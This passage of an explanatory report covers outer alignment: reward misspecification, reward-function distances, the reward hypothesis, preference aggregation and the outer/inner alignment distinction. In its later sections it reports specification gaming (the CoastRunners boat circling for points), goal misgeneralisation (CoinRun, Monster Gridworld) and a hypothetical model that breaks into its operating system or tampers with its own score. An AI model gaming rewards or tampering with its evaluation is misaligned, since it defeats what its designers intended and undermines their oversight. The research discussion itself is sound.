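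*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a similar tolerance for errors in the environment, which is also part of the posed problem. If engineers train a robot in a simulator, slight errors in the simulator's physics can reverse the ranking of two policies even when the reward function is perfect. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most 0.001 in total variation distance (the largest error in the probability of any event). With γ at 0.9, the largest possible return is 10, and the paper's simpler bound rules out cases where one policy is better by more than 0.1 in the simulator but the other is better by more than 0.1 in reality. With γ at 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and the bound rules out only reversals where both margins exceed 10. Small errors accumulate over long tasks, so a near match is less useful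 when distant rewards matter.

### A means mistaken for an end

A slight error in the rewards themselves can also completely spoil the best policy. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, describes a three-state environment where this happens, taken from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025).

The states are a common state worth 0 per step, an instrumental goal worth −1, and a terminal goal worth a large number M. The instrumental goal is only a means of reaching the terminal goal. For example, astronomers might wait months for a telescope, spend a tedious night calibrating it, and then make their observation. The system can stay or move when it is in the common state or at the instrumental goal, but the terminal goal always leads back to the common state. A move from the common state to the instrumental goal succeeds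 only with a small probability ε (epsilon), so the wait is long. A move from the instrumental goal always reaches the terminal goal.

The task never ends, and the notes rank policies by average reward per step. Take M = 20 and ε = 0.01. A system that always moves waits 100 steps on average in the common state, then spends one step at each of the other two. Its average reward is

$$\frac{0 \times 100 - 1 + 20}{102} \approx 0.19$$

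which is the highest possible. A system that reaches the instrumental goal and stays there averages −1, which is the lowest possible.

Suppose the designer recognises that the instrumental goal is useful and gives it a small positive reward. Van Roy uses M/20, which is 1 here, and leaves the other rewards as they were. Under this proxy, always moving averages (1 + 20)/102, or about 0.21, while staying at the instrumental goal averages 1. The best policy under the proxy is therefore for the astronomers to calibrate for ever, which is the worst policy under the true reward function. With these numbers, any reward above 20/101, or about 0.2, for the instrumental goal is enough to cause this.

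Marklund and colleagues define this error precisely. Let V\*(s) be the value of a state, meaning how much extra reward the system can expect in the long run from being there, compared with the best average. The proxy r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β (beta) if, after positive scaling and the addition of a constant,

$$\hat{r} = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some β above 0 and up to 1. With β = 0 the proxy would be the true reward function. Setting the value of the common state at zero, the instrumental goal has a value of about 18.6 in this example, although its reward is −1, because a large reward is one step away. A degree of conflation just above 0.06 then makes staying there the best policy. Their theorem covers smaller errors too. However small the degree of conflation, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every best policy under the proxy has a true average reward of −1.

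Marklund and colleagues chose the environment to be this sensitive, and they attribute the result to two features: states with high reward are hard to revisit, and some state with low reward but high value is easy to occupy repeatedly. If the system cannot stay at the instrumental goal, the same bonus does no damage, because the system can collect it only once per cycle, on the way to the terminal goal. They expect similar failures in more complex environments but leave a general theorem for future work.

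Potential-based shaping would also have prevented the error. If the designer had given the instrumental goal a potential of 2 and the other states 0, the system would gain 2 points on arriving there and lose them on leaving, while staying would add nothing. Over a long run the extra rewards average out to zero, so staying would still average −1. Both designs encourage the system to reach the instrumental goal, but only the misaligned one rewards it for staying there.

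### Measuring the distance between reward functions

If some near matches are harmless and others disastrous, a measure that tells them apart would help. Comparing the rewards number by number doesn't work. As Skalse and colleagues point out in *STARC*, doubling every reward changes the numbers but not the ranking of policies. Two sets of tiny rewards with opposite signs are numerically close but rank policies in opposite orders.

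EPIC, which Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, first converts each reward function to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping. It then measures the correlation between the two sets of standardised rewards, which removes the effect of scale. It samples the start and end of each move independently, without using the environment's dynamics, so on the grid it would include jumps from one corner to the opposite one. Two reward functions can therefore have a small EPIC distance because they agree on large rewards for impossible jumps, even if they rank real policies in opposite orders.

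EPIC guarantees a limit on the harm, but that limit grows with the size of the rewards, including rewards that no policy can collect. The limit can exceed the gap between the best and worst policies, in which case it guarantees nothing.

STARC distances use the environment's dynamics and remove S′-redistribution as well as shaping and scale. The distance between two reward functions is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way. When it isn't zero, it limits how much a designer can lose by relying on the proxy. Let J₁ be the true expected return and J₂ the expected return under the proxy, and suppose a change from policy π₁ to policy π₂ does not lower J₂. Then

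$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \times \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) \times d$$

where d is the distance and U is a constant for the environment. If U × d is 0.05, the change can cost at most 5% of the gap between the best policy and the worst. A matching lower bound shows that a large distance always goes with a large possible loss, so the measure doesn't raise false alarms.

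The theorem proves that U exists but not that it is small, and the guarantee becomes less useful as U grows. In the three-state example, the best policy under the proxy loses the whole gap between the best and worst returns. If the same thing happened in a discounted task, U × d would have to be at least 1, so either U would be large or the distance d would be large even though the error in the rewards looked slight.

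Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small, randomly generated environments. The loss from optimising one reward function instead of the other had a correlation of 0.778 with EPIC and 0.856 with a comparable STARC distance. For a simulated robot arm with continuous movements, they had to estimate STARC from samples. The estimates put five reward functions in the expected order but were too high. The estimate was about 0.9 for a harmlessly shaped version of the true reward function, whose real distance was 0, and about 1.7 for a version with every sign reversed. A designer can use estimates like these to help choose between candidates, but not to certify that any of them is safe.

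EPIC and STARC both need a true reward function to compare the proxy with. Muslimani and colleagues see this as a serious practical limitation, and their own measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, uses a stakeholder's rankings instead. To use EPIC or STARC, a designer who has only a person's preferences must first find a reward function that expresses them, and one may not exist.

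## Whether a person's preferences can be written as a reward function

A reward function can match a stakeholder's ranking only if the stakeholder has one and sums of rewards can reproduce it. Reinforcement learning researchers usually assume both. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, stated the assumption as the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a numerical reward.

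*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* identifies which preferences satisfy the hypothesis. Four of its five conditions come from the theory of choice under risk that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and the fifth concerns time.

### The four utility axioms

Completeness requires that, for every pair of lotteries, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone choosing between work as a teacher and work as a musician may do neither. If she found the two jobs equally good, an extra \$500 a year for the musician would make her prefer that job, but it doesn't.

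Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Suppose three flats rent for \$900, \$950 and \$1,000 a month, and each is a little bigger than the one before. A tenant who ignores a difference of \$50 prefers the second flat to the first and the third to the second. But he notices a difference of \$100, so he prefers the first to the third. Giving each flat a number can't reproduce these preferences, because the third flat's number would have to be both higher and lower than the first's.

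Independence requires that your preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option at the same odds. If you prefer an apple to a banana, you should also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted. A mother with one cinema ticket and two children may violate this axiom. She doesn't mind which child gets the ticket, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Under independence, the toss can't be better than handing the ticket over, because it only mixes two equally good results. Her ranking can satisfy the axiom if "got the ticket after a fair toss" counts as a separate outcome, but the designer of a reward function would then have to include the fairness of the procedure among the features the reward depends on.

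Continuity requires a break-even point. If A is best, C is worst and B lies between them, some lottery over A and C must be exactly as good as B. A parent who says that no saving of time could justify any risk to a child's life, however small, denies that such a point exists. For the self-driving car, the crash penalty had to grow as the acceptable risk shrank. If no risk is acceptable, no finite penalty is large enough. (Few parents live by this rule, since most of them drive their children places.)

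Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u that gives higher numbers to better options and averages over chance:

$$u(pA + (1-p)B) = p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(B)$$

The ranking determines u except for its zero point and its unit, much as with temperature scales.

Psychologists have documented many ways in which people's choices violate these axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* answers that having a goal is different from pursuing it well. This is a fair answer for someone who misjudges the odds in a casino, but not for the mother, who might stand by her coin toss after any amount of reflection.

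Nor does it help with a common way of setting goals in business and engineering, which is to maximise one quantity while keeping the average of another within a limit. Suppose a manager wants as many parcels delivered as possible, provided that a van's average fuel use is at most 10 litres a day. There are three ways to run the van:

| Way of running the van | Parcels a day | Litres a day | Manager's rank |
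|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Slow | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Fast | 20 | 14 | 3 (over the limit) |

A coin toss each morning could decide between steady and slow, or between fast and slow. On average, the steady–slow mixture delivers 7.5 parcels on 7 litres, and the fast–slow mixture delivers 12.5 on 9. Both are within the limit, so the manager now prefers the mixture with fast, which violates independence. Continuity also fails, because adding any chance of a fast day to steady running pushes the average above 10 litres and makes the manager rank the mixture below slow. There is therefore no mixture of steady and fast that the manager likes exactly as much as slow.

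A designer might try to replace the limit with a penalty, for instance by giving 1 point per parcel and subtracting a fixed number of points per litre. Steady scores higher than slow only if the penalty is less than about 0.83 points per litre, and higher than fast only if it is more than 2.5, so no penalty makes steady score highest.

### From a utility to a reward for each step

A utility function gives one number to a whole trajectory, while a reward function gives one to each step. A utility function can always be converted into rewards if each reward is allowed to depend on the entire past. The designer sets the reward for each step to the change it makes in the utility of the trajectory so far, and the rewards then add up to the utility of the complete trajectory. But the number of possible pasts grows quickly. After ten moves on the three-by-three grid, there are 4¹⁰ possible action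 sequences, which is more than a million.

The passenger who wants the lowest average squared cost satisfies all four axioms, but her preferences can depend on what she has already spent. At the start of a journey, she prefers a certain cost of 60 to an even chance of 10 or 100. If she has already spent 200 on an earlier leg, she prefers the gamble, because its average squared total is (210² + 300²)/2 = 67,050, compared with 260² = 67,600 for the certain option. A reward that depends only on the current step can't produce this switch.

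The additional condition in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* rules such switches out. For each possible step t, there must be a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that putting t in front of two options multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t). In terms of utility,

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

where t · A means step t followed by A. The paper states the condition without utilities, by asking whether a person is indifferent between certain lotteries. Take the case where γ(t) is 1 and t is an hour in a waiting room. A person has an even chance of a massage or a tooth extraction, and one of the two will come with an hour's wait beforehand. The condition requires her not to care which one it is.

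From here the proof takes two lines. Let B be the empty history, in which nothing happens, and set its utility to zero. Call the utility of step t on its own r(t). The equation becomes

$$u(t \cdot A) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$$

Applying it again to each step of A in turn expresses the utility as a discounted sum of rewards, one per step. The converse also holds, so a person's preferences satisfy the five conditions exactly when such a reward function and discount factors exist.

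Many people violate the time condition when choosing between sums of money. They prefer \$110 in 101 days to \$100 in 100 days, but would take \$100 today over \$110 tomorrow. Adding the same hundred-day delay to both options reverses their preference, which can't happen if the delay only multiplies the value of each option by the same number from 0 to 1.

The discount factor in the theorem may vary from step to step. It equals 0 on a step after which nothing counts, such as the end of a game, and may be 1 everywhere else. It can also reflect how long a step takes. If an investor discounts by 6% an hour, and her robot has moves that last a minute and a charging step that lasts an hour, the right factor is about 0.999 for a move and 0.94 for charging. The outer alignment definition uses a single constant γ, which would misrepresent her preferences, so satisfying the five conditions doesn't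 guarantee a match in that form. The designer can avoid this problem by multiplying the discounts into the rewards before giving them to the agent, which then maximises a plain sum.

The theorem also covers cases where the designer and the agent observe different things. An insulin pump may have only a glucose reading, while the patient knows whether she felt shaky or slept badly. Her preferences are about what she experiences, so the five conditions apply to sequences of her observations. The reward may therefore depend on facts that the pump can't detect.

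### One fish, one chicken

Abel, Dabney and colleagues reached a more negative result in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), two years before the theorem was published. They considered a designer who describes a task by listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies or ranking trajectories. For each kind of description, they found tasks that no reward function based only on the current step can express.

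Their main case has two states and two actions. The acceptable policies are the two that take a different action in each state. For example, a kitchen robot might cook either fish or chicken at lunch and at dinner, for a household that wants one of each every day, in either order. Let the rewards for fish and chicken be a and b at lunch, and c and d at dinner.

| Menu | Return | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
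| Fish, then chicken | a + d | Yes |
| Chicken, then fish | b + c | Yes |
| Fish twice | a + c | No |
| Chicken twice | b + d | No |

The returns of the two acceptable menus add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable menus therefore can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. If the two acceptable menus tie for the highest return, all four menus tie.

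Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor doesn't help, nor does changing how actions lead from one state to another. Under any reward function, if a policy that chooses an action separately in each state isn't optimal, changing its action in some single state improves it there without making it worse anywhere. Suppose fish-then-chicken weren't optimal. Changing one meal would then give a menu with the same dish twice that was at least as good, which the household rules out. So both acceptable menus would have to be optimal. But then either dish would be optimal at either meal, so every combination would be optimal, including the same dish twice.

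The preference can be written as a reward function if the state at dinner includes what the robot served at lunch. A reward of 1 for a dinner that differs from lunch, and 0 for everything else, gives the acceptable menus a return of 1 and the others 0. According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Abel and others published a general method in 2022 for adding such information to the state. The four fixed menus also get the right returns if the household works out the reward from its own memory of lunch, even when the robot's state includes only which meal is next. A learning algorithm might then struggle, because the same fish dinner would earn 1 on some days and 0 on others.

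The household's preferences violate the theorem's time condition if each step records only the meal and the dish. The household has no preference between fish and chicken when dinner is considered alone. Zero times any discount factor is still zero, so the condition requires the household to have no preference after a fish lunch either, but it then prefers chicken.

Abel and colleagues kept the states fixed because rewards that depend on history become harder to learn from as histories grow. Their other examples include a robot that should always move in the same direction, whichever of the four it chooses. If the robot's state is only its position on a grid, no reward function makes exactly these four policies best. Recording the direction of the first move in the state would solve the problem but require roughly four times as many states.

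In another of their cases, Alice wants the robot to take a particular action in a state it never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce identical trajectories, so no reward function can separate them. A ranking of outcomes cannot separate them either, so this case is not a failure of outer alignment.

To estimate how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and checked whether some reward function made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly all their settings, at least some of the sets had no such reward function. The share of sets they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The share was higher when they let acceptable policies have different returns, as long as each had a higher return than every unacceptable one. For instance,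 a household that accepts any menu except chicken twice could give fish a slightly higher reward than chicken at both meals. Chicken twice would then have the lowest return, but fish twice would have a higher return than the mixed menus, which is wrong if the household likes all three equally.

They also give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward function if there is one and otherwise reports that none exists. Alice needs to know the environment to use it. For some tasks, each of several environments has a suitable reward function, but no single reward function works in all of them.

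### Other ways of stating an objective

Designers can also use objectives other than sums of rewards. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and determines, for every pair, whether one can produce all the rankings of policies that the other can. Four of the methods illustrate the trade-offs.

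| Method | How it scores a policy | A ranking it can express | A ranking it can't express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | Expected discounted sum of rewards | Sooner arrivals above later ones | One fish and one chicken, in either order |
| Reward machine | The same, but rewards can depend on a small memory of the past | One fish and one chicken, in either order | Never crashing above any constant risk per step, with all such risks tied |
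| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a true-or-false statement about the run holds | Never crashing above any constant risk per step, with all such risks tied | Arrival after four, seven and eight steps, all ranked differently |
| Limit-average reward | Average reward per step over an endless run | More parcels a day in the long run | A quick start above a slow one, if the two runs are the same afterwards |

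In the crash example, a car with a one-in-a-million chance of crashing at each step will eventually crash if the run never ends, so "the car never crashes" has probability 0. If the risk is exactly zero, the probability is 1. Discounted rewards can't reproduce this jump, because a tiny change in a policy changes its expected return only slightly. Temporal logic can express the jump, but in a world without chance it can sort runs into only two groups, because each statement is either true or false of a given run.

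One can also apply a further rule to the expected return, for example to require at least a 50% chance of success and give no credit for more. No utility function over trajectories can express this objective. It violates the utility axioms, and Subramani and colleagues leave open whether such objectives are reasonable. Utility functions can express many real targets that look similar. A contract that requires 95% of parcels to arrive on time usually refers to the parcels delivered in a given year, not to an underlying probability. The year's on-time rate is a feature of the trajectory, so a utility function can depend on it.

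More flexible methods exist, but they may be impractical. One scores policies by an arbitrary function of several expected returns. To express every preference it is capable of expressing, it may need a separate reward function for each combination of state, action and next state, which would be 9 × 4 × 9 = 324 reward functions on the three-by-three grid. Subramani and colleagues found no method that was both highly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques, although they didn't study the difficulty of optimisation in detail. They also considered only policies that depend on the current state alone, and some of their results would change for systems with memory.

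A designer who can't express a task with ordinary rewards can use other methods, and adding memory is often enough. But these methods all still rank every available policy, so they can't represent a person who has no view on which of two policies is better.

### Preferences with gaps

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people often have no complete ranking of options for a reward function to match. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Someone may find neither option better without finding them equally good. They cite experiments in which people's preferences had gaps of this kind.

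Defenders of completeness reply that gaps in a person's preferences leave them open to exploitation. Suppose the woman choosing between teaching and music has an offer as a musician with the extra \$500. She has no preference between teaching and either music offer, so she agrees to swap this offer for teaching, and then to swap teaching for the musician's job without the extra money. She ends up with a worse offer than the one she started with. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

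She can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, so she would refuse the second swap. Tan and colleagues take this answer from recent work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, and use it to argue that rational people need not have complete preferences. The answer seems to work, so a designer can't insist that a stakeholder must have a hidden ranking on the grounds that she would otherwise be irrational.

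A reward function has to fill the gap in the stakeholder's preferences, because it gives both jobs an expected return. It either ranks one higher or makes them tie, in which case an extra \$500 would break the tie. Either way, it adds a judgement that the stakeholder hasn't made. The designer could settle for agreement on the pairs where the stakeholder does have a preference, but many reward functions might meet that standard, each filling the gaps differently. Tan and colleagues worry about how a system would act on the added judgements. It might, for example, steadily steer people towards certain careers because its objective ranks those careers higher, even though the people themselves have no settled view.

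They also argue that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, often at the moment of choosing, and that a bare ranking leaves the reasons out. Suppose a patient wants tight control of her blood sugar only because she fears for her eyesight. If a new drug protects her eyes, her old ranking of glucose readings is no longer a good guide to what she wants. Shi and Knox's advice to ask why each item matters would help here, since it would lead the designer to include eyesight in the outcome, but it wouldn't help with reasons nobody thought to ask about.

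Preferences can also be a poor guide to what is good for someone. People adapt to bad circumstances, and a patient used to neglect may ask for very little. Some preferences are cruel. This is a serious objection to the idea that a system should do whatever satisfies its user's preferences, but not to outer alignment, which requires only that a reward function rank outcomes as a certain person does. A burglar's robot could have a perfectly aligned reward function even though nobody ought to serve the burglar's preferences.

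Tan and colleagues themselves give the best reply to the problem of gaps. They accept that a single numerical reward can be appropriate for narrow tasks without sharp practical or moral dilemmas. People buying groceries or planning a trip can usually say how much they would pay for better quality or how much extra time they would accept for more comfort. The passenger who values a minute at between 40 cents and \$1 fits this description.

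Even a narrow task can contain a sharp dilemma. A program that sets lockdown rules has few possible actions, but its reward function has to specify how many weeks of lockdown are worth preventing one critical illness. An official may have no answer. For such tasks, it would be better to show her the options that her stated preferences leave open and let her choose than to pick a number for her.

### Several stakeholders who disagree

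Lockdown rules also affect millions of people, who disagree about them. Each person may have a consistent ranking while the group has none. Suppose one third of a town ranks strict rules over mild rules over no rules, another third ranks mild over none over strict, and the last third ranks none over strict over mild. Two thirds then prefer strict to mild, two thirds mild to none, and two thirds none to strict, so majority voting violates transitivity even though each person's ranking is transitive.

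In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed what a consistent group ranking has to look like. Suppose that every person satisfies the utility axioms, that the group's ranking does too, and that the group prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. If people also agree on the probabilities, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,U_i$$

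Here n is the number of people, Uᵢ is person i's utility function and wᵢ is its weight. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should consider each equally likely. But equal weights mean little until someone decides how to compare one person's units of utility with another's.

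Rescaling a reward function is harmless when there is one stakeholder, but when two stakeholders' reward functions are added together, it changes how much each person's preferences count. Suppose two passengers share a self-driving car. Both give a safe drive 10 and staying parked 0. The nervous one gives a crash −990 and the bold one gives it −90, so they accept crash risks of up to 1% and 10% respectively. Adding their numbers gives 20 for a safe drive and −1,080 for a crash, so the car should drive if the risk is below about 1.8%. If all the bold passenger's numbers are multiplied by ten, his preferences stay the same, but the sums become 110 and −1,890, and the car should drive at any risk below 5.5%.

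The combined reward function is also misaligned with each passenger's own preferences. With the limit at 1.8%, it ranks driving above staying parked when the risk is 1.5%, which is too high for the nervous passenger. When the risk is 5%, it ranks staying parked higher, although the bold passenger would like to go. Someone has to decide what the group's ranking is before a reward function can match it perfectly.

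The company that builds a system often decides how to combine people's preferences without saying so. Chatbot developers commonly pool comparisons from many paid reviewers and fit a single reward function to them. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 result that this amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option a point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. The rule ignores how strongly voters feel. For example, if six reviewers mildly prefer a reply with a joke and four find the joke deeply insulting, the reply with the joke still scores higher than the one without it.

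A developer could instead give more weight to the people most at risk of harm, or let copyright holders veto the copying of their work. Tan and colleagues prefer to give up on a combined ranking of everything and have the people affected negotiate standards for each kind of system, such as traffic rules for self-driving cars. They expect people to agree on such standards more easily than on a common scale for all outcomes. That is plausible, but negotiated standards often set a limit on an average, which ordinary rewards may be unable to express, as in the van example.

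Tan and colleagues suggest that when people cannot agree and a system affects few people besides its user, each person could have their own system. The two passengers could buy separate cars with different crash penalties, though pedestrians would still have to share the road with both.

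## An aligned problem and an aligned solution

Suppose the two passengers do buy separate cars, and each car's reward function fits its owner exactly. Training still has to produce a policy that can drive the car, and that policy may turn out badly for reasons unrelated to the reward function. Researchers began to name these two problems, bad reward functions and policies that fail for other reasons, in the late 2010s, and have since defined the distinction in several ways.

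### Wishes, blueprints and behaviour

In 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind distinguished three specifications of an AI system. The ideal specification is what the designers wish for. The design specification is the blueprint they use to build the system. The revealed specification is the one that best describes what the system does.

The designers of a delivery robot might want it to deliver parcels quickly without hurting anyone. If they award a point per parcel and no penalty for injuries, the reward function doesn't match what they want. If they do subtract points for injuries but train the robot in an empty building, the reward function may be fine, but the robot could still knock people over when deployed because it has only learned to take the straightest line.

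Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, call a gap between wish and blueprint outer misalignment, or specification gaming, and a gap between blueprint and behaviour inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralisation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still divides the sources of misalignment this way. But the revealed objective isn't always unique. In the empty building, the robot's behaviour fits both "deliver quickly" and "deliver quickly without hurting anyone", and we can tell the two apart only when people arrive.

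Sources differ on what belongs in the blueprint. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) includes the training algorithm in it, along with the environment and the reward function, so choosing an unsuitable algorithm counts as a specification error. Knox leaves the algorithm out of the problem, so he would count the same choice as a mistake in solving the problem.

The terms outer and inner alignment come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Training selects among possible systems by a criterion called the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is the reward function. The selected system may itself be an optimiser, which searches through possible plans and picks one by its own criterion, the mesa-objective. For example, a route planner trained to minimise travel time might learn to score routes by how much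 of each runs along main roads, because main roads were the fast ones in the city where it trained.

The outer alignment problem is then to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers intended, and the inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. This definition of inner alignment is narrower than the one Shah and colleagues use. A robot that acts on habit and never searches through plans has no mesa-objective, so it can't be inner misaligned in the 2019 sense, even if it harms people.

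### Judging an objective by its best models

The 2019 paper didn't define when an objective matches a goal, and Hubinger returned to this question in 2020. He wrote about loss functions, which are scores that training reduces, but a reward function with its sign reversed is also a loss function. He looked only at the models with the lowest loss, because he thought it was close to impossible for the loss itself to equal what people care about, even allowing for a different scale and an added constant.

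Later that year, he defined an objective as outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, in the limit of perfect training and infinite data, is intent aligned. A model is intent aligned if perfectly pursuing the goal its behaviour seems to serve would involve no action that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. A model can therefore be intent aligned even if it makes mistakes in pursuing that goal.

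For this reason, Hubinger denied that outer and inner alignment are enough for good behaviour. Together they produce a model whose apparent goal is acceptable, but the model must also pursue that goal competently in unfamiliar situations.

Hubinger judged an objective at perfect performance, although no real training run reaches it. His reason was Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once somebody optimises for it. An objective may work well with today's systems and fail with better ones. Knowing that the optimum is safe removes some of that worry, though he accepted that things could still go wrong before a system reaches it.

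He used this to compare ways of training language models. If training pushes a model to write what a particular person would have written, a perfect model writes exactly that, and we know roughly what people are like. If training pushes it to write what the person approves of, nobody knows what a perfect model would write. It could be very persuasive nonsense. (Hubinger's own scheme was more elaborate and let the person consult the model.)

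Knox looked for a precise definition of outer alignment, found none, and wrote his own. It requires the problem given to the optimiser to be aligned, "regardless of whether the resultant solution is aligned in practice". This report uses his definition, with his ranking standard as the test of whether the problem is aligned. Hubinger's test also ignores how any actual training run goes, but it considers only the best possible models, while Knox's considers the whole ranking.

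A reward function that ranks all policies as the stakeholder does puts the stakeholder's favourites on top. To conclude that it also passes Hubinger's test, we must assume that people in general would accept the stakeholder's favourite policy. The burglar's robot meets Knox's standard but fails Hubinger's because people in general would not accept the burglar's favourite policy.

The converse fails even for a decent stakeholder. One reason appeared in the grid example, where a reward function ranked the direct route first but put the slower trips in the wrong order. Hubinger's later definition is weaker still, since it requires optimal policies to be acceptable, not to be the ones the stakeholder likes best. If a car loses a point for every metre it moves and receives no other rewards, its optimal policy is to stay parked forever, which harms nobody and arguably meets the definition. Yet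 this reward function gives −10 to a crash after ten metres and −10,000 to a safe trip of ten kilometres.

The test also gives odd results when nothing is optimal. If the reward is whatever number a system writes down, with no upper limit, every policy has a better one, so "every optimal model is aligned" is true only because there are no optimal models. Knox's lecture has a less contrived case, from a 2019 paper by Naik and colleagues on discounting in tasks that never end. A learning system with limited capacity may be able to represent one policy that does best from one cell of a grid and another that does best from a different cell, but none that does best from both. If "optimal" means best from every state, the system can't learn an optimal policy. In both cases the reward function still ranks the outcome distributions, so Knox's question still makes sense.

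### Hacked computers and memorised answers

Readers of Hubinger's posts raised two opposing objections. One is that his test is so strict that nothing can pass it. Take any model that performs optimally, and imagine a copy that first breaks into the operating system of the computer it runs on and then gives exactly the same answers. The copy is also optimal, because the loss function scores only answers, but it is plainly not aligned. Since every optimal model has such a copy, no loss function with an optimum is outer aligned. The reader who made this argument allowed one exception, for loss functions that depend on more than the model's answers.

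In *Is “outer alignment” meant to be applicable in the general case?*, Hubinger replied to a related question that he would count every possible channel as part of the model's input and output. On this view, breaking into the operating system is an output, so the copy and the original are different functions. That seems right, but it only helps if the loss function scores the extra channel. Otherwise, the loss function will still score the two models as equally good, and will still fail. Hubinger similarly counted security holes that let a model tamper with its own score as outer alignment failures, because he saw the ways of hacking a loss function as part of its specification.

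The ranking definition leads to the same conclusion more directly. If a stakeholder prefers the model that leaves the operating system alone to the one that breaks into it, a reward function that gives both equal returns is misaligned. The designer has to make the reward depend on whether the break-in occurs.

The other objection is that the test is too easy. A model could score perfectly by memorising the right answer to every training example. That wouldn't make it aligned, because it might do anything on a new question. And if memorising counts as optimal but never as aligned, no objective could count as outer aligned.

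Hubinger answered that "infinite data" meant optimal performance on every input the model is ever given, including after deployment. He didn't want to require good answers to every input it *could* be given, because that would depend on what might have happened. For reinforcement learning, he meant the optimal policy in the environment the system actually experiences.

This deals with the lookup table that covers only the training set. It doesn't rule out a bigger table that covers everything the model will ever meet, but such a table would at least behave well for as long as anyone used it. The drawback is that whether an objective is outer aligned now depends on which situations the model will meet, so the same reward function could be outer aligned for one company and not for another. Hubinger also conceded that a reward function may not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer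 alignment starts to break down as a concept in such cases. The ranking definition has the same problem, because an outcome with no defined reward has no place in the ranking.

### Right and wrong problems, good and bad solutions

The problem and the solution can each be aligned or misaligned, which gives four cases. Below, "aligned solution" means a policy that serves the stakeholder when deployed. This differs from inner alignment, because a policy that faithfully pursues a bad reward function is inner-aligned but may not serve the stakeholder.

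| | Solution serves the stakeholder | Solution does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned problem** | Apple collector trained on long runs | CoinRun; apple collector trained on short runs |
| **Misaligned problem** | Flawed grader with a weak optimiser | CoastRunners |

In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They wanted the boat to finish the race, but they used the game's score as the reward, and the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The system found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

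Here both the problem and the solution are wrong. The reward function ranks circling in the lagoon above finishing the race, so a better learning algorithm would only make the boat circle more efficiently. The boat was still inner aligned in the broad sense of the term, because it pursued exactly what earned points. A worse learner that had learned to follow the other boats would have come closer to what the researchers wanted.

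CoinRun is a platform game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a system on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the system often ran past it to the end of the level. The reward function ranked reaching the coin above missing it, wherever the coin was, but the training levels never separated "get the coin" from "go right". Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with more varied training levels and found that this prevented the failure without changing the reward function.

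Shah and colleagues' own game, Monster Gridworld, gives an aligned and a misaligned solution to much the same problem. A system earns +1 for each apple and −1 each time a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. The researchers trained one system on 25-step runs and another on 200-step runs, then tested both on 200-step runs.

In the first 25 steps, monsters are almost always present, so collecting shields is sensible. Later, the systems have often destroyed all the monsters, which makes shields useless. The system trained on long runs then switches to apples, while the one trained on short runs keeps collecting more shields than it should and gets fewer apples. Its training contained the information it needed, since it had eaten apples and never earned anything for a shield. Training on runs of 100 steps was enough to fix the problem.

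This case also shows why the word "optimal" should be used carefully. A policy that always prefers shields can do nearly as well as the intended one over 25 steps, so an engineer who checks only short runs might conclude that the reward function doesn't distinguish between the two. Over 200 steps, however, the intended, apple-eating policy earns a higher return.

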